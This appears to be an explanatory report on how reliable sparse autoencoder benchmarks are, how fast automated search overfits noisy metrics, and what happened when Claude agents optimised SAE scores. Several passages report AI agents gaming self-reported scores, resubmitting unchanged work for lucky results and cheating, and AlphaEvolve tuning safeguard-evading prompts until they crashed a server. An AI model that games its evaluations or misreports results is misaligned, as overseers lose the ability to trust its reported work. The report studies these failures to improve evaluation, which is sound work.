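*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits six of SAEBench's metrics: autointerp, sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sae-probes. The last of these, added after SAEBench was published, is a version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Chanin left out absorption, which diagnoses one specific failure, and unlearning, which requires chat models.

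All six involve some chance, such as which 1,000 latents autointerp describes. Chanin measured reseed noise by running each evaluation five times with different random seeds on one SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and was trained on Gemma-2-2B. In the table, k is the number of latents a probe can use, and "top-10" means the test removes ten latents.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
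|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
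| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each evaluated once, must be to pass a 95% test for a real difference. If each score has standard deviation s, the difference between them has standard deviation s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the test multiplies s√2 by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, giving a threshold of about 3.93 × s. Two SAEs that score 0.30 and 0.36 on SCR top-500 could be equally good, while the same gap on sae-probes would be decisive.

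TPP does worst at its usual setting, which removes ten latents. The SAE's mean score there was 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.010. By the same formula, two SAEs' scores would have to differ by about 0.04 to be distinguishable, which is more than the mean score itself.

The pattern was similar on three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 and one for Llama 3.1, although the amount of noise varied by up to a factor of about two for most metrics. Judging by this noise alone, autointerp and both kinds of probing look precise enough for most comparisons. But rerunning the evaluation on a fixed SAE doesn't measure the variation from training, which matters when comparing two designs because each has to be trained from a random seed.

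### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, autointerp and both kinds of probing improved steadily. When the test removed 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores fell as training continued. TPP fell in all four SAEs, by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens. SCR also fell at its usual setting of ten latents in both BatchTopK SAEs. Someone who relied on these scores would have concluded that most of the training was harmful.

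Chanin's audit treats a score that falls during training as a sign that the metric is broken. This assumes that training makes an SAE better, but training mainly lowers reconstruction error. As the red-triangle example shows, an SAE could well become worse in some respects as its reconstruction improves, and a good metric's score should then fall. A falling score is a reason to suspect the metric, but we need SAEs of known quality to determine whether the metric is broken or the SAE got worse.

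### Telling similar SAEs apart

A useful metric also has to give different SAEs different scores. For the same four SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between their average scores by how much each score fluctuated between checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for autointerp. Autointerp therefore distinguished the SAEs poorly, even in a deliberately easy comparison between two designs and two levels of sparsity.

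Most research involves harder comparisons, between versions of one design with a setting changed. Chanin imitated this with four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes, from one to four, training sampled at each step. He trained each version from three random seeds for 300 million tokens, then divided the variation in every score among the version, the seed and the checkpoint. If the version accounted for more than 20% of the variation, he took that as reliable evidence of a real difference, because noise alone would produce such a large share less than once in a thousand times.

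Seven of 34 metrics passed. Four were basic scores that ignore meaning: three slightly different measures of reconstruction and the fraction of latents that are ever active. The other three were RAVEL's combined score and sae-probes with one and with five latents. Sae-probes did not pass with two, ten or 16 latents, so its success with one and five may be partly luck. For sparse probing with a single latent, the version accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%, so a researcher who trained each version once and picked the highest score would mostly be picking a lucky seed.

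The metrics that gave stable answers disagreed with each other. All four basic scores favoured the version with one sampled size on every seed, while sae-probes with five latents favoured the version with two on every seed. Across the metrics with at least some signal, the average rank correlation was +0.08 on the Matryoshka versions, compared with +0.44 on the four very different SAEs. A rank correlation is 1 when two metrics put the SAEs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when the orders are reversed. Rankings of four items are crude, but a correlation this close to zero means that which version scores best depends largely on the choice of metric.

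Reconstruction error is very steady, but going back to it could hide poor reproducibility between training seeds. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compared the latents of SAEs trained from different seeds, using random dictionaries as a baseline. With too little training compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between the SAEs' directions was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement about when latents were active lagged behind.

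### SAEBench against known features

To test whether the metrics identify better SAEs, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of L0. He then built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both active. He included combinations because a human concept may not correspond to one feature. For instance, a model might represent "the letter L" with one feature for the capital and another for the small letter. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the two true scores. A good metric should correlate highly with at least one of them.

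| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 16, single features | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, k = 16, combinations | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP top-10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP top-500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR top-10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR top-100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR top-500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

SCR top-500 tends to rank SAEs in the wrong order. At its usual setting of ten latents, SCR does fairly well in the table, and better than probing for single features. But Chanin built a perfect SAE, whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most frequent features, and SCR top-10 ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

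A plausible explanation is that SCR removes a fixed number of latents. A perfect SAE uses only one or two for the unwanted feature, so removing ten also deletes several unrelated latents, and removing 500 deletes an eighth of the dictionary. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature across many latents may lose less unrelated information when the same number are removed.

TPP top-500 has a fairly high correlation with MCC, although it fell during training. But the correlation was even higher, at +0.71, on the control tasks, which use features too rare for the SAE to have learned. Scores on these tasks should be unrelated to the quality of the SAE, so TPP top-500 apparently doesn't measure how well the SAE has separated the features it has learned.

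Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP. The case against TPP is strong, since at its usual setting the standard deviation is about two-fifths of the score and the score has almost no correlation with MCC. The case against SCR depends more on the setting. Chanin also counts it as a failure that the correlation of SCR top-10 with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when he changed the artificial data, for example by making features active more often. But each of those correlations comes from only five trained SAEs, which is too few to justify rejecting SCR while excusing single-feature probing. On one of the same variants, the correlation for single-feature probing was 0.00, which Chanin attributes to an irregular relation between MCC and L0. The low rank of the perfect SAE is better evidence against SCR, because no sensible measure of quality should put it below a third of the imperfect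 ones.

### Why sae-probes did best

Chanin credits sae-probes' reliability to two design choices. It averages over 113 datasets, compared with five in ordinary sparse probing, so the quirks of any one dataset matter less. It also sets the strength of each probe's regularisation (a penalty on large weights that keeps a classifier from fitting noise) by cross-validation, which means trying several strengths and keeping whichever works best on examples set aside from training. The score then depends less on a hand-picked setting. By contrast, SCR's correlation with MCC fell from +0.79 to +0.54 when Chanin changed the number of examples its probe processes at a time from 16 to 64, a setting unrelated to the SAE. He did not test sae-probes' two design choices separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

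Sae-probes still can't detect some serious flaws. Chanin took a working SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent was active on the same text as before but pointed in some other latent's direction. Such an SAE can't reconstruct anything and would be useless for steering. The sae-probes score was 0.881 both before and after the shuffle. Autointerp stayed at 0.790, because it too depends only on when latents are active. RAVEL, which edits the model through the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An automated search that kept changes based on sae-probes alone could ruin the decoder without lowering the score.

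The useful range of the score is also narrow. The trained SAE scored 0.881, and an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have the same L0, scored 0.745. Only the difference of 0.136 reflects learning, so a new design that gains 0.01 has improved by about 7% of that range.

Probing also saturated on SynthSAEBench. With 16 latents, probes for single features were more than 99% accurate on almost every trained SAE, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can combine several imperfect latents and set its own threshold for each, so it corrects many of the faults that a person would meet when reading the latents one by one. This probably also explains why probing tracks MCC better than F1, since a latent that is active too often barely reduces the probe's accuracy. Probing for combinations of features correlated more strongly with MCC, so harder tasks might delay saturation. Nobody has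 yet found a metric for language models that reliably tracks F1, which is closer than MCC to what a monitor needs.

### How far the audit reaches

Chanin could not test autointerp or RAVEL against known features, because autointerp needs text that a language model can describe, RAVEL needs a language model to edit, and SynthSAEBench has neither. Autointerp is the suite's one direct attempt to measure whether people could understand a latent, but the audit showed only that its results are similar each time. The evidence that sae-probes tracks true quality is indirect, because the artificial tests used ordinary sparse probing.

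The experiments on training and discriminability used one layer of one language model, Gemma-2-2B. The four SAEs with long training runs had one seed each, and the Matryoshka versions had three, the minimum needed to split up the variation. The finding that most metrics can't separate similar SAEs is more likely to hold than the exact list of seven metrics that passed.

Using SynthSAEBench to evaluate SAEBench is also somewhat circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is realistic because it reproduces findings from language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction. If SAEBench's rankings are unreliable, agreeing with them is weaker evidence of realism. SynthSAEBench also reproduces the gap between SAEs and logistic regression, and that evidence does not have this problem. They concede that real networks may have properties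 nobody has thought to simulate, and they recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on language models.

Nobody seems to have replied to the audit or independently replicated it by December 2026. Other researchers have begun to use the artificial data, though not always in its standard form. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a new method on this data. It uses as many latents as features in one experiment, and it turns off the rule that makes a feature's strength depend on its parent's. Both changes alter the task, so the results can't be compared directly with the published scores.

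## Why does faster search make a flawed metric more misleading?

If a researcher tries ten changes to an SAE and an agent tries a thousand, the agent's best score will usually overstate the SAE's quality more, even when both use the same metric. Luck inflates the best of a thousand scores more than the best of ten. A longer search also reaches more unusual SAEs, on which the score may no longer track quality, and reuses the same test data more often. These errors need separate treatment because rerunning an evaluation corrects for luck but doesn't fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

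### The luckiest of a thousand

Suppose an agent makes n changes to an SAE and none of them matters, so the versions' scores differ only by noise. The table shows how far the best score will lie above the true one on average, assuming the noise is normally distributed. It uses the noise that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found when only the random seed changed and the SAE stayed fixed. The standard deviation was 0.022 for SCR top-500 and 0.002 for sae-probes with five latents.

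| Versions tried | Standard deviations above the mean | False gain, SCR top-500 | False gain, sae-probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.071 | 0.006 |

Hill-climbing gives the same result, because an agent that keeps only the changes that beat its best score so far ends up with the highest of the n scores. The false gain grows slowly, roughly doubling when trials increase a hundredfold. Even so, a false gain of 0.071 is a fifth of that SAE's average SCR score.

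A lucky score also makes the agent more likely to reject real improvements. After 100 worthless changes, the SCR score to beat is about 0.055 too high. A change that truly adds 0.03 will then pass only about one time in eight, unless the agent scores the current best version again.

These figures leave out the noise added by training each new version from a random seed. If training noise were as large as reseed noise, the combined standard deviation for SCR top-500 would be 0.022 × √2 = 0.031, and the best of 1,000 equally good versions would appear to gain 0.10. In the audit's comparison of four similar Matryoshka SAEs, the best-scoring SAE was different for each of the three training seeds on nine metrics, including SCR at its usual setting.

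Luck can also come from the code. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that had won a selection on 31 classification tasks with fresh programs for the same ideas. The winners scored 0.38 accuracy points higher in one set-up and 0.45 in another, and this advantage came from the particular program rather than the idea. The estimates are uncertain because both confidence intervals come close to zero, and in one analysis removing a single task nearly eliminated the advantage.

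### How much of a gain to believe

In practice some changes do help. Treat each score as quality plus noise, with both normally distributed and independent of each other. Write σ_q² for the variance of quality among the candidates and σ_e² for the variance of the noise. Then

expected true gain = observed gain × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Both gains are relative to the average candidate, and the fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a version of this formula.

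If the candidates' true SCR scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, the expected real share of an apparent gain is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000484) = 0.17, so a candidate that appears to gain 0.06 has probably gained about 0.01. On sae-probes, with noise of 0.002 and the same spread in quality, the share is 0.96.

More search still helps under this formula, but less than it seems. With the SCR numbers, the best of 10 candidates appears to gain 0.037 but really gains 0.006, while the best of 1,000 appears to gain 0.078 but really gains 0.013. The agent could do better with the same number of evaluations by testing fewer candidates more carefully, because averaging m evaluations divides the noise variance by m. If it scores 100 candidates ten times each, the winner appears to gain only 0.031 but really gains 0.021, compared with 0.013 when it scores 1,000 candidates once each. This also requires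 less training, since the agent can evaluate one trained SAE ten times but has to train every new candidate.

Google DeepMind ran into this kind of noise when searching for better probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs so far. It generated about 2,500 designs for probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. The team thinks a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happened to score well. In response, the team ran several seeds per evaluation.

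The search still closed about half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe. Real differences between designs were large in this case. With a typical seed, a simple linear probe had a test loss of 0.064, and the best design had a test loss of 0.025. Picking the best of 100 seeds on validation data lowered test loss by a median of only 0.003.

The formula assumes normally distributed errors, which makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the gap is independent of the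 goal, which seems more realistic for SAEs.

Software bugs can cause extreme errors, and *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, warns that they can inflate validation scores. If one change in 1,000 triggers such a bug, a researcher who tries ten changes has a 1% chance of triggering one, and an agent that tries 1,000 has a 63% chance. If the agent does, it will keep the buggy version because no working version scores as high.

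### Beyond the range where the score works

A metric can mislead a search even when its scores contain no noise. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, which often occur together. One of them, regressional Goodhart, is the selection on noise described above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with drafting basketball players by height alone, and describes it as the easiest variant to beat because Bayesian reasoning like that in the shrinkage formula corrects for it.

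In extremal Goodhart, the search moves outside the range in which the metric was correlated with the goal. For example, wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Matching Pursuit may be a similar case. It has the best reconstruction on SynthSAEBench but a poor MCC.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the metric breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the metric without teaching them anything. A search that rewards low L0 can fail similarly, because feature absorption lowers L0 while making the latents less reliable.

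Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals, like the people in a story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An AI agent rewarded only for its score could be that second agent, but selection can produce much the same result without any intent to cheat. Kramár and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve improve prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Because the scoring code counted a missing response as a success, AlphaEvolve sometimes made the prompts so long that they crashed the server.

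Gao and colleagues measured how far a search can go before it does harm. They studied reward models, which are neural networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and which developers use to train language models. Because human judgements are expensive, the team let a large reward model stand in for the person and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and the team picked the one that a small reward model scored highest. As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answers rose and then fell, following the curve

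gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model normally writes, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held in a test at n = 60,000. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score rises from 0.83 at n = 10 to 1.00 at n = 100. It then falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000, which is worse than the score from picking among ten answers.

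Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because under the shrinkage formula a higher observed score always means a higher expected true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. β was smaller for larger reward models, so a better proxy can withstand more search. In 2022, Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects because their models were too weak to attempt any, but today's agents are far more capable.

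Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much search a given amount of preference data can support. Suppose there are M comparisons between answers, and a limit K on how far selection may move the answers, on the scale of d² above. They prove, for a simplified model, that the true gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, and up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the predicted shape closely. When the search picks the best of n answers, K is roughly log n. The number of candidates worth trying therefore grows about in proportion to the number of comparisons, and search beyond that is wasted or harmful.

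With no comparisons, the bound is zero. SAE research is somewhat better off, because there are theoretical reasons to expect sparse, accurate reconstructions to be useful. But the field seems to lack a large set of reliable judgements about which of two SAEs is better, so if the analogy holds, it has little to support a long search.

### Wearing out the test data

Averaging an evaluation over more random seeds reduces the noise that changes from run to run, but it doesn't stop an agent from adapting to quirks in the test examples, which often stay the same.

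The danger depends on whether earlier scores influence later choices. Suppose someone fixes k classifiers in advance and tests them all on n examples. The chance that at least one measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), so the largest error grows only like √(log k / n). For n = 4,000 and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 0.027 with ten classifiers and 0.036 with 1,000.

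*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how this breaks down with an attack on a machine-learning competition's leaderboard. A contestant submits k lists of random yes-or-no answers and keeps those that score above 50%. Each surviving list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so a majority vote among them agrees more often still. The contestant has learned nothing about the task, but the vote's apparent advantage over chance grows like √(k/n). Leaving out constant factors, √(k/n) is 0.5 for k = 1,000 submissions and n = 4,000 examples, while √(log k / n) is 0.04.

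Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what the contestant can learn from the leaderboard. The organiser fixes a step size, say 0.01. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old best score again, so the contestant can't tell whether the submission fell just short or far short. A step of 0.01 allows at most about 100 improvements. This keeps the number of possible leaderboard histories small enough that the organiser can cover them all at once with the bound for choices fixed in advance.

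With a suitable step size, the error of the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the contestant uses the feedback. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). The Ladder's guarantee applies only to how well the best score so far estimates performance on new data of the same kind, so it does not correct a metric that measures the wrong thing.

The guarantee also weakens if one contestant holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the same accuracy with ten accounts takes about ten times as many examples. The same problem would arise if ten agents each had their own Ladder on a shared test set and pooled what they learned. Sending all their submissions through a single Ladder avoids this.

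Ordinary searches overfit much less than the attack does. In the real competition that Blum and Hardt examined, 1,785 submissions produced little overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude agents improve models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each, and scores on validation data and unseen data stayed close throughout. A version of the Ladder that reported only whether each model was a new best worked at least as well as reporting full scores. They argue that the scores stayed close because good strategies can be described briefly. Given descriptions of at most 32 tokens, fresh agents matched 38 of 41 record-setting models, and a description that short can hold little information about the quirks of the validation data.

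*AIRA_2* cites a less reassuring result from earlier work on competition problems. Choosing an agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of submissions that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap overstates the loss from choosing by validation score, because choosing by test score also favours submissions that were lucky on the test. *AIRA_2* also attributes part of the gap to agents gaming scores they reported themselves. Bertran and colleagues prevented this by computing the scores outside the agent's control.

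Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, counted how often an automated search accepted changes that didn't help. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and the search kept whichever scored best on the same 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs, it accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples. Accuracy still rose by 7.04 percentage points, though the reused examples overstated the gain by 0.43 points.

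Sun and colleagues' method tells the language model only which change it has accepted, and demands stronger evidence as the search goes on. It accepted no false changes and gained 7.02 points. The false changes accepted without this method therefore barely reduced final accuracy, but they made up one in five of the accepted changes. That is tolerable for someone who only wants a good classifier, but it is a much bigger problem in research, where other people build on individual findings.

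### What automation changes

Most obviously, faster search allows more trials. A hundredfold increase roughly doubles the false gain from luck and multiplies the worst-case error from reused test data by ten. It can also take a search past the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, after which the true result gets worse. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) points out that agents can change hypotheses, code and data in response to the same validation score, whereas older automatic tuning normally kept to a fixed dataset and a predefined set of models. This freedom gives agents more ways to reach the extremes.

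An agent can test more candidates by training each SAE briefly and scoring it once, but these trials are often noisier, which increases σ_e².

Agents that run on the same language model may propose similar ideas, which narrows the spread in the ideas' quality without reducing the noise. In the SCR example, halving that spread, σ_q, from 0.01 to 0.005 cuts the believable share of a gain from 17% to 5%. Similarity does help on a fixed test set, as Bertran and colleagues note from earlier work, because models that make similar predictions give a search fewer ways to fit quirks in the data.

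People also judge results against their expectations. Someone who sees SCR jump by 0.07 after a trivial change will probably suspect a bug or a lucky seed, in effect applying the shrinkage formula with a small σ_q. A loop that keeps every higher score in effect sets σ_e to zero, and some agents have resubmitted unchanged work to try for a higher score by chance. Promising results fool people too, as Kantamneni and colleagues admitted, but a person can look into each result when there are only a few, and can't read a thousand overnight.

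### When cheap checking wins

Agents also speed up checking, easily enough to correct for luck. To keep the false gain from 1,000 candidates as low as the false gain from ten, an agent needs (3.24/1.54)² ≈ 4.4 times as many evaluations per candidate. Rerunning only the winner takes even fewer evaluations. Twenty fresh evaluations after 1,000 trials add 2% to the total and estimate the winner's SCR score with a standard error of 0.022/√20 = 0.005, provided the original lucky score is left out of the average. The agent can also retrain the winner from new seeds and run ablations, which are tedious for a person, by removing the winner's changes one at a time to see which matter.

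Efforts to prevent overfitting to test data are often limited by data rather than labour. A held-out test solves the problem if the agent freezes its chosen model and uses the test once, as in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*. Bertran and colleagues found a check that needs no extra test data. A fresh agent tries to reproduce a result from only the training data and a short description of the strategy. To test this, they gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. Fresh agents failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. They also failed on 6 of the other 64, so the check raised few false alarms.

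Rerunning an evaluation doesn't help when the metric measures the wrong thing. An SAE with a shuffled decoder gets the same sae-probes score on every rerun, and ablation can only confirm which change raised the score. Faster search then outpaces checking unless someone brings in a different kind of evidence. Kramár and colleagues tracked metrics that AlphaEvolve was not optimising. They ran a short search, worked out why those metrics lagged behind the optimised one, and repaired the set-up before starting a longer search. This works only if the extra metrics don't share the flaw, so RAVEL would help with the shuffled decoder and autointerp would not. The team also reports that building and repairing the set-up took a lot of work, and faster trials alone do not reduce that work.

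## What happened when AI agents were told to raise interpretability scores?

The scores went up, sometimes by a lot. In March 2026, David Chanin reported that Claude had raised the best F1 on SynthSAEBench from 0.88 to 0.97 in about two days, but he could not show that the changes improved SAEs for language models. In May, researchers at Microsoft and the National University of Singapore reported using agents to improve interpretable models for tabular data. Some of the agents cheated, but the best of the resulting models still helped on a separate task. The second team used a score closer to the tool's real use and could check its results far more easily.

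### Two days on SynthSAEBench

In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin wrote a file of instructions and ideas, then ran Claude Opus 4.6, a version from early 2026, in a loop with a prompt to follow the file. In each round, which he calls a research sprint, Claude picked an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Each training run took about 20 minutes, which allowed about 72 runs a day. Chanin steered by editing the list of ideas while Claude worked. He also told Claude to look at related fields before starting a sprint.

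By the first morning, Claude had raised F1 from 0.88, the best score in the benchmark's own paper, to 0.95. After another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, F1 reached 0.97, matching logistic regressions trained on the right answers. MCC, which measures whether the latents point in the right directions, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. To estimate how much higher MCC could go, Chanin gave a decoder the true activity of the features, so that it only had to learn their directions. This decoder reached an MCC of about 0.87 with 4,096 latents, so Claude had closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between the original score and Chanin's estimate.

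Luck can't explain the 0.09 rise in F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso retrained the standard designs from five seeds, the scores for most designs varied too little to see on their graphs. Even if the standard deviation of F1 for Claude's SAEs were 0.005, the luckiest of 1,000 identical runs would gain only about 0.016.

Claude's SAE really was better on the artificial data. An SAE could score well on F1 by filling its dictionary with copies of the easiest features, because each latent counts towards whichever feature it matches best and several latents can match the same feature. But MCC pairs latents with features one to one, so copies would have lowered it, and Claude's MCC went up.

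### Where the ideas came from

Chanin lists five changes that made up the final SAE, which was a version of the Matryoshka design.

| Change | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Falling L0 | Starts training with more active latents than the target and lowers the number steadily | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Detached inner levels | Stops the first 128 latents from learning from the errors of the middle-sized dictionaries, but not from those of the full one | An option in Chanin's code, which he also hinted at |
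| LISTA encoder | Corrects the first guess about which latents are active | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| TERM loss | Gives more weight to samples that the SAE reconstructs badly | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sorting by frequency | Keeps the most often active latents in the smallest dictionary | Chanin, with Claude writing the code |

Claude found the papers behind the LISTA encoder and the TERM loss by itself. Chanin credits the LISTA encoder with a few percentage points of the improvement and calls the effect of the TERM loss very minor. The TERM loss's effect is small enough that it could be noise, though the total improvement is not. He gives no separate figures for the other three changes, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from Claude's own ideas.

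Sorting by frequency is the change Chanin trusts most. A Matryoshka SAE normally has to learn common concepts in its earliest latents. If a later latent learns a common concept first, training has to remove the concept from that latent and relearn it in an earlier one. Sorting moves the latent forward instead. It also moves latents that have stopped being active to the outermost level, where training can put them to use again.

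None of the five was entirely new. Readers of the post pointed out that an earlier project, Llama Scope, had also lowered the number of active latents during training, and that researchers had tried classical algorithms like the one behind LISTA on SAEs in 2024. Claude had the advantage of knowing something about both fields, while Chanin had not heard of LISTA. Chanin thinks an expert in both would have found the idea obvious.

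### How the LISTA encoder works

An ordinary SAE encoder estimates which latents are active in a single step. It makes mistakes when latents overlap, because a strong concept also raises the value of every latent that points partly in the same direction. Classical algorithms for this problem start with an estimate, find what it fails to explain, and correct it repeatedly until it stops changing. *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010) trained a neural network, called LISTA, to get close to the final answer in a few steps. An ordinary SAE encoder amounts to one step of LISTA.

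Claude's version adds one correction:

1. Compute the latents' values as usual, h = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc, and keep only the largest. Call the result z.
2. Subtract what z explains from the activation, which leaves the remainder r = (x − b_dec) − W_dec z.
3. Pass the remainder through the same encoder weights and add 0.3 times the result: h′ = h + 0.3 W_enc r.
4. Keep only the largest values of h′. These are the final latents.

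Suppose an SAE has three latents, A, B and C, with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). It uses the same directions as encoder weights, has no offsets, and keeps the two latents with the largest values. The activation is x = (4, 2, 0), which is 4 of A plus 2 of B. The first guess gives A a value of 4, B a value of 2 and C a value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the encoder wrongly keeps A and C.

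A and C together rebuild (5.44, 0, 1.92), leaving a remainder of (−1.44, 2, −1.92). The encoder turns this remainder into −1.44 for A, 2 for B and −2.4 for C. Adding 0.3 times these numbers to the first guess gives 3.57, 2.6 and 1.68, so the encoder now keeps A and B. Their values are still slightly wrong, but F1 measures only whether the right latents are active, and they are.

Claude trained the encoder and decoder together through all four steps. This makes Chanin uneasy because latents that the last step discards still affect training, even though they don't have to help reconstruct the input. Blocking their influence worked badly, and he doesn't fully understand why.

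With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more of the variance but its latents tracked the true features less well, even though more corrections should in theory bring the encoder closer to the best answer. The same happened when Chanin and Claude let the SAE learn the factor of 0.3, or learn separate weights for each correction. Chanin suspects that extra steps let the SAE exploit accidental overlaps between features, as Matching Pursuit did on the same benchmark.

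This is plausible because most of the benchmark's features have no latent of their own. When one of these features is active, the first guess leaves much of it in the remainder, and each further correction can approximate it with latents for concepts that aren't present.

The comparison may also have a flaw. In Chanin's published pseudo-code, the second correction subtracts the new reconstruction from the previous remainder instead of from the activation, so it removes most of the activation twice. This makes no difference when there is only one correction. If the real code does the same, the versions with more corrections were not proper LISTA, and their poor results are weaker evidence against the idea.

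If Chanin had given Claude the same benchmark but told it to raise variance explained instead, the agent would have kept the extra corrections and built a worse SAE. In 2024, most of the field was optimizing for something close to variance explained.

### A second run, with a different answer

In the comments Bart Bussmann, the first author of the papers on BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, replied that he had run the same experiment two weeks earlier. His group of Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 with a method called leave-one-out refinement. After the encoder has chosen its latents, the method computes a score for each active one:

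s_j = r · d_j + z_j‖d_j‖²

Here r is the remainder, d_j is the latent's direction and z_j is its value. The score measures how much of the activation along d_j would be unexplained if this latent were switched off. If the score falls below a threshold, the method sets the latent to zero. In the example above, with A and C active, A scores −1.44 + 4 = 2.56 and C scores −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so the method removes C. It cannot switch on B, which the encoder missed. The method removed about a third of the active latents, and it works without retraining the SAE.

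The score of 0.989 is higher than the logistic regressions' 0.974, which Chanin had treated as the ceiling. A logistic regression detects each feature separately, using one direction. Both of Claude's methods can also use the other active latents to explain away a false signal, so they can in principle do better than any such probe. The two averages cover slightly different sets of features, so a close comparison is unreliable.

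Two separate runs arrived at the same kind of solution, a low-compute correction to the encoder's initial estimate, which is further evidence that the one-step encoder has a real weakness on this benchmark. It is weaker evidence about language models, because both runs used Claude and optimised the same artificial data. Bussmann had not tested his method on SAEBench either, though he expected the test to take few resources.

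### What happened on language models

Chanin then tested the changes on SAEs for language models but had no clear result by the time he published. The LISTA encoder seemed to break at a correction factor of 0.3, the best setting on SynthSAEBench. With a lower factor, he could not distinguish the encoder's effect from noise.

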